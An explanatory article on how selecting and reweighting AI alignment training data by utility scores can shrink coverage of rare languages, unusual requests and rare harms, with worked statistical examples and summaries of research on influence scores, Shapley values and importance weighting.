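# How choosing alignment data by usefulness affects rare users and unusual requests

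## What is utility-based reweighting, and which users and requests are rare?

Utility-based reweighting is a way of preparing an AI assistant's training data. A developer gives each candidate example a utility score, which estimates how much it will improve the model, and makes high-scoring examples count for more in training. The crudest version is pruning, which keeps only the top-scoring examples. Pruning saves money and often yields a better assistant on average. The concern is for users and requests that are already rare in the data: speakers of small languages and dialects, people who ask for unusual things, and the occasional request where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

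Suppose a team has a pool of multilingual instruction data to select from and a budget of 10%, so it can keep the highest-scoring tenth. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) gives realistic counts for such a pool. Its training data, drawn from the multilingual collection Aya, has 8,439 examples in Telugu, 1,749 in Malayalam and 334 in Kannada, a language of southern India with tens of millions of speakers. If Kannada examples score like the rest of the pool, the team keeps about 33 of them. If the scoring model handles Kannada poorly and only 3% of them reach the top tenth, the team keeps 10. Those 10 examples then have to cover everything Kannada speakers might ask about, including recipes, taxes and medical worries.

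### The data and the stages

Developers build an assistant in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, usually from trillions of words. During post-training, developers shape its behavior with far smaller sets of examples, called alignment data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both phases for a family of models whose training data anyone can download.

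Demonstrations come first. Each pairs a prompt with a response, which the model learns to reproduce through supervised fine-tuning. Next come preference pairs, which attach two responses to one prompt and mark one as better. Olmo 3 learns from them through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning comes last and uses prompts without responses. The model writes its own attempts, a checker or judge scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each stage.

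A team can prune data at any of these points, so a group removed from the demonstrations may still appear in the preference pairs. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) find in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that most post-training selection methods target supervised fine-tuning, while preference data and reinforcement learning get less attention.

### The weighted loss

Training works by lowering a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts what its examples contain. With N examples in the pool, the weighted version is

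L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ(θ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, lossᵢ for the loss on example i, and wᵢ for that example's weight. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1/N. Reweighting allows the same total weight to be divided in any other way. Pruning gives each of the k kept examples a weight of 1/k and every other example a weight of 0. Xu and colleagues define selection this way, as a special case of reweighting, and Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, use the same weighted sum for supervised fine-tuning. An example with zero weight contributes nothing to the model's updates during that stage of training.

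Since the weights sum to one, a group's share of the loss is the sum of its members' weights. Selection can reduce that share, the number of examples behind it, or both. If the Kannada speakers' retention rate (the share of their examples that survives) equals the 10% budget, each surviving example weighs ten times as much as before, and Kannada keeps its old share of the loss. But it still drops from 334 examples to 33 and loses most of the variety in what people asked. If the retention rate is 3%, Kannada's share of the loss also falls to three tenths of what it was. This fraction is the enrichment ratio, a group's share of the kept data divided by its share of the pool. A group with a ratio of 1 may still have too few examples left.

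### Two uses of weights

Statisticians used weights long before anyone trained a chatbot, mostly for a different purpose: to correct a sample that does not resemble the population of interest. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the standard form. The importance weight of an example x is

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_pool(x),

the probability of x in the target population over its probability in the sample. Multiply each loss by this ratio and average over the pool, and p_pool cancels, which leaves the average loss over the target. If Kannada speakers write 0.3% of the pool and the developer expects them to be 3% of users, each of their examples gets a weight of 10.

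The correction becomes unstable when the ratios are large and the sample is small. One remedy in the survey is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier. With a power of one half, the Kannada weight falls from 10 to about 3.2. The survey also covers samples already filtered by a biased process, where the right weight is inversely proportional to an example's chance of selection. A selector (any rule that scores examples and decides which to keep) can reduce that chance to zero for some kind of example, and then reweighting the remaining examples cannot restore that kind.

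Utility weights instead reflect which examples will improve the model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) argues that an example's utility should depend on its effect on the resulting model's performance, not on outside rules of thumb. Xu and colleagues add that a text's value varies with the objective, the model and the stage of training. A Kannada example may have almost no value when the developer measures progress on English questions, but a great deal when the test is in Kannada. Its value also depends on whether the objective is average performance or performance on the worst-served group.

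People confuse the two uses because the algebra is the same. Zeng and colleagues show that any selector amounts to importance weighting of the pool towards some distribution. In the corrective use, the developer names the target population and derives the weights from it, whereas in the utility use, the developer computes scores that imply a target population nobody chose. The same Kannada example could have a weight of 10 under one procedure and 0 under the other.

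### How developers score usefulness

Five families of score account for most of the work on alignment data.

- **Loss or perplexity** measures how surprising the model finds a response (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token), and one common approach, which *DataFlex* (2026) describes, gives larger weights to examples with higher loss.
- **Rated quality** is a mark from another model, which reads the prompt and response and grades them for accuracy, clarity or complexity.
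- **Influence** estimates, usually from gradients, how training on one example would change performance on a validation set; the method LESS scores an example by how closely its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the target task.
- **Preference margin** is the gap between the model's implicit rewards for the preferred and the rejected response, and *MiniRec* (2026) describes a method that uses this gap to find difficult but informative pairs.
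- **Pass rate** is the share of a model's attempts at a reinforcement learning prompt that succeed, and the selectors in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) include one that drops prompts with no learning signal and another that gives priority to intermediate difficulty.

Pass-rate filtering removes problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt with the average for the same problem, so these problems provide no difference to learn from. The filter also works on demonstrations. *SWE-Master* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, excluded such problems, and the share of issues the agent resolved rose from 54.2% to 57.8%.

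"Quality" is the least clearly defined of these words. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) call it underspecified in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. To test it, they sorted instruction data by one simple metric at a time, split each ranking into low, middle and high bins of roughly equal token count, and trained a separate model on each bin. The best predictor of usefulness was the response ratio, which measures how much of an example is answer and is far from what most people would mean by quality.

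### Why teams select at all

Developers prune data partly to cut training costs, which multiply because they rarely run post-training only once. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times to find good settings. Another reason is noise. A pool drawn from many sources contains wrong answers, and a model will learn those as readily as right ones. The pools also contain redundant examples. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites near-identical duplicates making up 3–14% of tokens in some web-scale pretraining data, and notes that even after deduplication not every example is necessary. Wu also lists imbalance as a defect of training data, with low-resource languages badly underrepresented. Pruning by score is meant to reduce noise and redundancy, but it isn't designed to fix imbalance.

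Two papers from 2023 made small datasets respectable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 demonstrations, 750 of them from community forums and 250 written by hand. In a human study, people preferred its answers, or found them equal, to those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and it generally beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Their explanation was that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a style of answering. LIMA is a poor precedent for ranking by score alone, however. Zhou and colleagues deliberately evened out their sampling across forum topics, and in a separate experiment varied prompts gave better results than uniform ones of similar quality. (They also discarded five forums as too niche.)

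Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, automated the choice by asking ChatGPT to grade each of the 52,002 demonstrations in the Alpaca dataset for accuracy from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. On four test sets, with GPT-4 as judge, the resulting models beat models trained on the full dataset. They also beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Human raters compared the larger version with its full-data counterpart on 160 prompts and gave it 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. For the smaller version, training time fell from 80 minutes to 14 and the estimated cost from $27.31 to $4.78, but it lost about two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

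Later work still supports small demonstration sets. The influence-based method in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) matches or beats training on the full data while using 10% of it, though its pipeline also enforces diversity. Reinforcement learning may be different. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) summarises recent experiments as favouring small, hard and diverse sets for supervised fine-tuning, but larger sets of challenging, though not too difficult, prompts for reinforcement learning.

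### Rare users, unusual requests and rare harms

"Rare" here means making up a small share of the pool, which need not mean rare in the world.

Rare users are people whose language, dialect or way of writing seldom appears in the data. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 real chatbot conversations, is 61.8% English and 18.0% Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%. Which languages are rare can also depend on accidents of recruitment. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) gathered 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and Spanish dominated alongside English partly because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. Counting languages also overlooks people who mix them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a developer's pipeline that detects and removes demonstrations with "unnatural language mixing". Depending on what the detector counts as unnatural,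 this could remove ordinary writing by bilingual people, many of whom switch languages mid-sentence.

A request is unusual when its task, format or combination of demands is uncommon, and it can come from anyone, including a native English speaker. Programming was an unusual request in the Alpaca data. Chen and colleagues found 718 examples that mentioned Python, Java, C++ or C#, about 1.4% of the pool. Their filter kept 85 of these, removing 88.16% of the coding examples compared with 82.25% of the data overall, an enrichment ratio of about 0.67. Few people would call programming a niche use of an assistant today, so a pool can be a bad guide to what users will want.

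Rare harms are situations in which a bad response could cause serious damage, such as a disguised request for help with violence or a person in crisis who does not say so outright. Each failure matters more here than in the other rare categories, so a model that mishandles only one request in ten thousand may still be unacceptable despite its excellent average. The opposite error, over-refusal, affects people whose harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. The categories also overlap. A Kannada speaker who hints at an overdose is rare in both language and type of request, and a data pool may contain no examples of that combination.

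### Coverage is not behaviour

Coverage is how well the kept examples represent the kinds of case in the pool, and behaviour is what the trained model does. Losing coverage need not harm behaviour, because a model learns a great deal in pretraining and can apply what it learns in one setting to another. LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn dialogue, yet the model could hold a coherent conversation. Adding just 30 dialogues dramatically improved its conversations, so the gap in coverage had harmed its behaviour, but very little data was needed to repair it. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) applies this distinction by testing models in Telugu while leaving Telugu out of every post-training mixture.

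AlpaGasus shows how hard it can be to link the pruning of coding examples to a loss of coding skill. Chen and colleagues attribute their model's weaker coding to the heavier pruning of those examples. Coding was one of seven skills, out of 29, on which the model showed no advantage over the full-data model. But in their own results on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, the filtered model scored slightly higher than the full-data model, with 12.20 against 11.69 at the smaller size and 15.86 against 15.74 at the larger. These margins are too small to count as a gain, but they are also hard to reconcile with a serious loss.

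Early evidence on rare harms is even more limited. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 with some toxic or malicious content. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent, and did worse when that intent was implicit. Without a comparison model trained on more safety examples, it is unclear whether the shortage of data caused those failures. Data selection can also change a model's behaviour without removing any topic, for example by changing how readily it refuses requests.

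The choice of test matters as much as the choice of data. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on the LIMA examples with one tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. When GPT-4o judged their answers to school-level maths questions, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model more often, even though that model got a significant number of answers wrong.

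## How can a score that raises average performance remove rare cases?

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy for a small group falls sharply. Suppose 2% of users belong to a rare group, and data selection makes the assistant one point more accurate for everyone else and 20 points less accurate for them. The average rises by 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 points, so a team that looks only at the average will adopt the selection method. *LACS* (2026), which proposes a pruning method, warns that selection can most harm minority or difficult examples even when it doesn't use their labels, and that accuracy over a whole task is therefore not enough to justify deployment.

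The arithmetic explains why nobody notices when rare cases are removed, but not why a score would disfavor a rare group. This can happen in several ways, most of which don't require any prejudice in the scoring rule.

### One cutoff, two groups

In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 examples, 2,000 come from a rare group. The majority's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rare group's scores follow the same distribution, shifted down by half a standard deviation. This gap is modest, and about 31% of the rare examples still score above the majority's mean.

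To keep the top 10%, the team needs a cutoff t that satisfies

98,000 · [1 − Φ(t)] + 2,000 · [1 − Φ(t + 0.5)] = 10,000,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The solution is t ≈ 1.27. A majority example must therefore sit 1.27 deviations above its own group's mean, and a rare example 1.77. About 10.1% of the majority clears the bar but only 3.8% of the rare group, which leaves 76 rare examples where random choice would leave 200. If the team keeps only the top 1%, about 5 survive where random choice would leave 20.

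The tighter cut removes a larger share of rare examples because the upper tail of the lower-scoring group thins out faster. At any score s, the density of rare examples relative to majority ones is exp(−0.5s − 0.125), which is 0.47 at the 10% cutoff and 0.28 at the 1% cutoff. Budget matters in alignment data too, although the direct evidence concerns model behaviour, not groups of users. Zeng and colleagues measured how much a model trained on quality-selected data differed from one trained on randomly selected data in behaviours such as refusal and verbosity. The difference was about twice as large at a 1% budget as at 25%.

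If both groups instead have the same mean and the rare group has a standard deviation of 1.5, the 10% cutoff moves to about 1.29. That is only 0.86 standard deviations above the mean for the rare group, so about 390 rare examples survive. The group now gets nearly double its fair share of 200, whereas before it lost more than half of that share. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for hiring and admissions. With equal means, a single cutoff favours the group with more variable scores when fewer than half of the candidates are selected, and the other group when more than half are. Dropping only the worst tenth of this pool would therefore remove about 390 rare examples instead of 200.

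A rare group may well have both a lower mean and a wider spread. The table shows roughly how many rare examples remain in each case.

| Budget | Random choice | Lower mean | Wider spread | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 740 |
| 10% | 200 | 76 | 390 | 234 |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 115 | 58 |

In the last column, the two groups have equal retention rates when (t + 0.5)/1.5 = t, which gives t = 1, a budget of roughly 16%. The rare group has the lower retention rate at any larger budget and the higher rate at any smaller one.

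Whether selection removes rare cases therefore depends on the score. A judge that gives higher scores to polished standard prose would produce something like the "lower mean" column for dialect speakers. Selecting for high loss tends to have the opposite effect and can over-select rare text, because models often assign rare text low probability.

### When the scorer is less accurate on unfamiliar text

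A wide spread of scores can mean that the rare examples vary more in quality, or that the scorer makes larger errors on them. Emelianov and colleagues model the second possibility. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the scorer is exact on the majority, and random error accounts for the rest of the rare group's spread. The 10% cut still keeps 390 rare examples, but their true quality averages only 0.94, against 1.76 for the majority examples it keeps. A good retention rate can therefore hide the fact that many rare examples were kept because random error raised their scores, while better ones were removed.

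The textbook correction is to pull uncertain scores towards the mean. With both means at zero, the best guess of an example's true quality is

[σ²_true / (σ²_true + σ²_error)] · score.

Here the error variance is 1.25, so the factor is 1/2.25, or 0.44. This shrinks the rare group's deviation from 1.5 to 0.67. Correcting for the scorer's uncertainty therefore reduces the number of the group's examples that survive the same 10% budget from 390 to about 56. Even without an explicit correction, a model judge will have much the same effect if it gives middling scores to anything it interprets poorly.

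This correction maximises average quality in the model, but it requires knowing each group's error variance. Emelianov and colleagues proved that when the team doesn't know it, equal retention rates give better average quality than one cutoff on the raw scores. Protecting a group's share need not lower average quality, at least when random error is the only problem.

Automatic tools perform worse on small languages. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked four widely used collections of English–Luxembourgish sentence pairs. The share of sentences labelled Luxembourgish that were in another language ranged from 0.77% to 99.42%. These collections are translation data, but the paper describes a similar problem in alignment data. Automatically generated Luxembourgish instructions were less fluent and less precise because the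 models that generated them were weak in the language. A language can therefore keep the same number of labelled examples in a dataset even when many of them are useless to its speakers.

### When a valid example resembles noise

A selector can fail to distinguish a mistaken example from an unusual one, because both have high loss and both may disagree with everything similar in the pool. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) describes a common test for rarity, which checks whether the model becomes much less likely to predict an example's given label when that example is left out of training. A mislabelled example also passes this test, because nothing else in the data would lead the model to the wrong label.

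For this reason, people who select for high loss often discard the highest-ranked examples as noise. Zeng and colleagues include this as an option in their loss-based selector. In the wider-spread example, the top 1% contains about 115 rare examples, so the group makes up 11.5% of what is discarded but only 2% of the pool. If the team then trains on the next 9%, it keeps about 275 rare examples, compared with 180 under random choice, so the group is still over-represented even though its most unusual members have been removed.

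It is statistically reasonable to be wary of rare data, because nobody can estimate its effect reliably. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) discusses a parallel case, choosing which facts about a person a decision system should use. Dropping facts that few people report can improve accuracy, but the facts that matter to minority subgroups are the most likely to be dropped.

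### How the validation set sets the price

Influence scores depend on a validation set, and somebody has to decide who is in it. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from a single training step. If the model takes a step of size η on training example z, its loss on validation example z′ changes by roughly

−η · ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩.

Here g is the gradient, the direction in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. Averaged over the whole validation set, the usefulness of z is proportional to

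score(z) = ⟨g(z), ḡ⟩,

where ḡ is the average validation gradient.

Suppose a share p of the validation set comes from the rare group. Every rare example has gradient r and every majority example has gradient m, and the two gradients are equally long and at right angles. The average validation gradient is then ḡ = p·r + (1 − p)·m. Because the inner product of r and m is zero, a rare training example scores p·|r|² and a majority one scores (1 − p)·|m|². If the rare group makes up 1% of the validation set, its training examples score 1/99 as high as majority examples. If the group is absent from the validation set, its training examples score zero, however well written they are.

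Right angles are an extreme assumption, and only measurement can tell how far the gradients of, say, two dialects diverge. If the cosine of the angle between r and m is c, the majority's advantage becomes

(1 − p + pc) / (p + (1 − p)c).

With p still at 1%, a cosine of 0.1 cuts the advantage from 99 to about 9, and a cosine of 0.5 cuts it to about 2. A cosine of −0.1 makes the rare score negative, so the selector treats the group's examples as harmful.

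Gradient length also affects the score. With raw inner products, rare gradients about ten times longer than majority ones would cancel the 99-fold handicap, because the length counts twice, once in the training example and again in the validation average. LESS removes part of this compensation by using cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each training gradient. Xia and colleagues made this change because raw inner products favoured short responses, which have larger gradients.

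LESS also partly remedies this by averaging gradients within each subtask of the validation set and scoring a training example by its highest score on any subtask. For TydiQA, a question-answering test in nine languages, one validation example per language was enough to define a subtask. This prevents a language with its own subtask from being diluted, but a dialect that nobody listed is still averaged into a larger subtask. Separate subtasks don't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that influence scores had very different scales across tasks with equal numbers of validation examples.

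In an experiment in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), influence selection chose 1,000 examples from a pool of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general instructions (Dolly). With quotas for length but none for source, it chose only mathematics problems, and the resulting model got only 10% right on a small mathematics test. Adding an equal quota for each source raised this to 65.5%. This comes from one random seed, but the gap is far larger than the test's sampling error, and it means that excluding the general instructions hurt performance even in mathematics.

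### Scores that allow for redundancy

The simple influence score can remove rare cases partly because it treats the thousandth majority example as being as useful as the first. In small-scale tests, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) found that selecting by influence without accounting for interactions between examples gave worse results than random selection.

Shapley values are an alternative that does allow for redundancy. An example's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much it adds to performance, taken over every possible subset of the other examples. Brajovic and colleagues work this out for an idealised pool of separate clusters, in which any one member is enough for the model to get its cluster's test cases right. Each of a cluster's n members then receives u/n, where u is the accuracy that the cluster contributes. If u is proportional to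 the cluster's share of the test set, an example's value is proportional to

share of the test set / share of the pool,

which is the same ratio as an importance weight. A group with 1% of the pool and 1% of the test cases gets exactly the same value per example as the majority. A group missing from the test set still gets nothing.

Rare groups have fared worse in real data than this model suggests. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) studied nine tabular datasets, not alignment data or language models. In a set of climate simulations, 91.3% of which had succeeded, two Shapley-based methods gave lower values to the rare failures. Removing the lowest-valued 20% of examples worsened class balance in most datasets. Results for the balance of sex and age varied more.

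One plausible reason for the difference is that in a real classifier, a rare example can shift the boundary between classes and lower accuracy for the majority, whereas in the idealised pool it can't hurt anyone else. A variant of the score that separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on others gave the two climate classes similar values, which fits this explanation.

A group that appears in the validation set may still be undervalued if its few examples there are poor. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added noise to validation sets and found that the values of training examples shrank towards zero.

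### Selection in several rounds

Teams often filter the same data more than once. Suppose rare examples survive each round at 0.4 times the majority's rate, close to the 0.37 in the first cutoff example. After three rounds, the ratio of rare to majority examples falls to 0.4³ = 0.064, or about 6%, of its original value. If the majority loses half its examples each round, it shrinks from 98,000 to 12,250, while the rare group shrinks from 2,000 to 16.

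This multiplication holds only if each round uses an independent score. Using the same score twice is equivalent to using one stricter cutoff, because keeping the top half and then the top fifth of that half leaves the same 76 examples as a single 10% cut. If the second round uses an independent score with the same half-deviation handicap, about 57 remain. Each round must also select from the examples the previous round kept. Demonstrations and preference pairs usually come from separate pools, so losses at those two stages don't multiply.

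Even so, training can link the rounds, because a model trained on filtered data may produce or score the next batch. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) describes this in models that train repeatedly on their own solutions. These models collect too many solutions to easy problems and too few to hard ones, and the imbalance grows until solutions to the hard problems almost disappear. In this case the relative retention rate falls from round to round, so assuming a constant 0.4 would be optimistic. Zeng and colleagues suspect that behavioural drift also compounds across post-training stages, but they tested only one stage.

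### Could the rare examples be redundant?

The best reason to doubt that removing rare cases matters is that models may transfer what they learn from common cases to rare ones. A model that learns to calculate percentages in English may not need to learn this again in Kannada, so a selector that drops the Kannada percentage examples may lose nothing of value.

Some groups lose nothing when fine-tuning data leaves them out. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on data from two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. However, a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when fine-tuning left that source out. The models had already been trained on a random sample of the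 data, much as an assistant has already been pretrained. A group's rarity in that earlier sample did not reliably predict whether it would lose accuracy. The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representations was a better predictor.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offer a formula that makes it possible to say what transfer would have to achieve. They model a group's error as

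σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. (These p and q are fitted exponents, and δ is the error that more data won't remove.) The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group itself, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone. If σ is zero, the group's own examples are redundant.

Selection at a fixed budget leaves n unchanged, so compared with a random baseline, the rare group in the first cutoff example loses only because n_g falls from 200 to 76. With an exponent of about 0.5, which Rolf and colleagues found when classifying images of animals and vehicles, the group-specific term grows by about 60%. With the exponent of 0.074 that they found for reviews of history books, it grows by 7%. They fitted these exponents to larger groups and caution against reading the estimates too literally.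 For the rare group's total error to stay the same, the better examples chosen from everyone else must reduce the shared part by as much as the group-specific part grows.

An influence selector with a mostly majority validation set marks rare examples down most severely when transfer from majority data is weakest. The inner product ⟨r, m⟩ measures, to a first approximation, how much a training step on majority data helps the rare group. When it is zero, rare examples receive the full 99-fold penalty, and majority data can't replace them. When the two gradients largely agree, majority data can replace much of the rare data, but the penalty is also small. This reasoning covers one small step, and transfer over a whole training run could be better or worse.

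Evidence from alignment data suggests that training in one language improves performance in others, but less than training in those languages directly. In *English is Not All You Need*, adding a second language to English-only fine-tuning raised median accuracy in that language by 9.27% on a tool-calling task and by 8.4% on mathematics. Languages absent from the mixture gained 3.38% and 1.6%, very roughly a third as much on tool calling and a fifth as much on mathematics. These indirect gains were smaller for low-resource languages unlike those in training. For reinforcement learning, *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found transfer from English-only training unstable. Adding one parallel language gave the largest single improvement, and further languages gave smaller ones.

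Luxembourgish should be close to a best case for transfer from other languages, since it is closely related to German, borrows heavily from French and has strong state support. Philippy and colleagues still conclude that transfer works well only alongside good data in the language itself. But models did better when the examples in their prompts paired English, French or German instructions with Luxembourgish answers than when both were in Luxembourgish.

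The part of a skill that matters most for safety can fail to transfer. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tuned a model on English instructions for handling hate speech and tested it in other languages. The model still recognised harmless content nearly perfectly but did notably badly on slurs, which differ between languages.

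## Do importance weights change what a large model learns?

If a pool contains too few examples from a rare group, a team can keep every example and give the rare ones more weight. In theory, the right weights make the average training loss match the average loss over whatever population the team chooses. But a large neural network that trains for long enough can learn nearly the same model whatever the weights. Teams probably don't train assistants that long, so weights are likely to affect them, but the direct tests on alignment data measure general skills rather than performance on rare groups.

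### What weighting can correct

Importance sampling weights each example by the ratio p_target / p_pool, which turns an average over the pool into an average over the target population. Suppose a pool is 99% English and 1% Kannada, and the model's average loss is 1 on English and 3 on Kannada. The plain average is 1.02. If the developer expects equal numbers of users in each language, the weights are about 0.505 and 50, and the weighted average is 0.99 · 0.505 · 1 + 0.01 · 50 · 3 = 2, which is correct for those users. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that a single sample may give a figure that is too high or too low, but the errors cancel out over many samples.

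The weighted average covers only the kinds of example that the pool can contain. If a tenth of the target users write in Tulu, another language of southern India, and the pool has no Tulu, the weighted loss omits those users, and the calculation gives no sign that they are missing. The correction therefore requires every kind of case in the target population to have some chance of appearing in the sample, a condition that *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) calls shared support.

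Large weights also make the average noisier. If the losses are independent and all have variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of n examples has variance σ²/n, so the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

examples. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

Take 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 are rare, and give each rare example a weight of 50. The weights add up to 99,000 + 50,000 = 149,000, so the rare group makes up about 34% of the loss. The squared weights add up to 99,000 + 2,500,000 = 2,599,000, which makes n_eff about 8,500. The team has 100,000 examples but the precision of 8,500, because so much now depends on 1,000 of them. A gentler weight of √50, or about 7, keeps n_eff at about 75,500 but gives the rare group only 6.7% of the loss. Kimura and Hino also describe a weight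 with a ceiling,

p_target / [(1 − λ) · p_pool + λ · p_target],

which can never exceed 1/λ. With λ at 0.1, a ratio of 50 becomes about 8.5.

The effective sample size, n_eff, also limits what a neural network can learn about the target population. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves an upper bound on a network's error on that population. One term in the bound grows with the mismatch between the two populations and, for exact density ratios, is proportional to 1/√n_eff. In the example, this term is about 3.4 times as large as it would be for 100,000 examples drawn directly from the target. Reweighting also cannot give the team more than 1,000 different rare examples.

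### Weighting an example or repeating it

Models train on small batches, which makes the noise worse. About 72% of batches of 32 drawn from the same pool contain no rare example, so most updates use no data from the rare group. When a batch contains exactly one, that example carries 50/81, or 62%, of the batch's weight. Drawing rare examples more often and counting every loss equally would put about 11 of them in each batch.

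In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared repeating scarce translation data with giving it a larger loss weight. They trained models to translate English into Romanian, which had 600,000 sentence pairs, and into either French or Czech, which each had at least 40 million. The two methods are mathematically identical if every update uses the whole dataset. When updates used batches, loss weights made them noisier (the variance of the gradient's size was 2.25, against 0.62 for repetition) and the model learned more slowly, although both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. But when they repeated the Romanian examples heavily alongside French, the model began to overfit those examples before it had finished learning French.

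Li and colleagues' remedy was to repeat data from small languages heavily at first and then return to the natural proportions. In a larger translation experiment, this raised scores for low-resource languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and lowered scores for high-resource languages by 0.2 points. It also helped the smaller languages in a test on pretraining data. They did not test alignment data, but slow learning from loss weights could matter more there because alignment runs are much shorter.

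### When the weights stop mattering

The best-known evidence against importance weights comes from image classification. Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but the effect faded until no clear relationship remained.

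On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Among models that differed only in their random starting point, 78% did. These numbers aren't quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Still, changing the relative weight by a factor of 65,536 seems to have mattered little more than changing the random starting point.

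The effect of the weights also faded on text, when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, however, BERT's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, and people typically fine-tune it for three or four.

L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton regard the L2 result as more of a puzzle than a solution, because the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection with it. A developer who wants rare examples to count 50 times as much has no principled way to choose a penalty that achieves this.

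Vo (2025) got similar results in a small single-author replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. It repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three random seeds, and the differences had vanished by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. With imbalances of up to 16:1, which is where a team would want to use weights, weighting did not correct the predictions, with or without L2. Vo also found that weighting had negligible benefit when the mix of animals and vehicles within each class changed between training and testing, but this is weak evidence about weights because every model in that test scored about 50% on a two-way choice.

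### Why the effect fades

The explanation lies in how the usual classification loss behaves once a model gets every training example right. For a correctly classified example, the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−margin), where the margin measures how far the example lies on the right side of the boundary. The model can then keep reducing the loss without moving the boundary at all, just by scaling up its outputs. If R is the scale and mᵢ the margin at scale one, example i contributes roughly

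wᵢ · exp(−R · mᵢ) = exp(−R · [mᵢ − ln(wᵢ)/R]).

Weighting an example by w therefore acts like shifting its margin by ln(w)/R. For a weight of 256, ln(w) is about 5.5, so the shift is 0.55 when R is 10 and only 0.0055 when R is 1,000. As R grows, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss whatever their weights, and training pushes the boundary towards the position with the widest gap around it, which depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

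Xu, Ye and Ruan prove this for linear models and show that a neural network's margin behaves the same way when regularisation is very weak. The argument also explains Byrd and Lipton's regularisation results, because an L2 penalty stops R from growing without limit and dropout does not.

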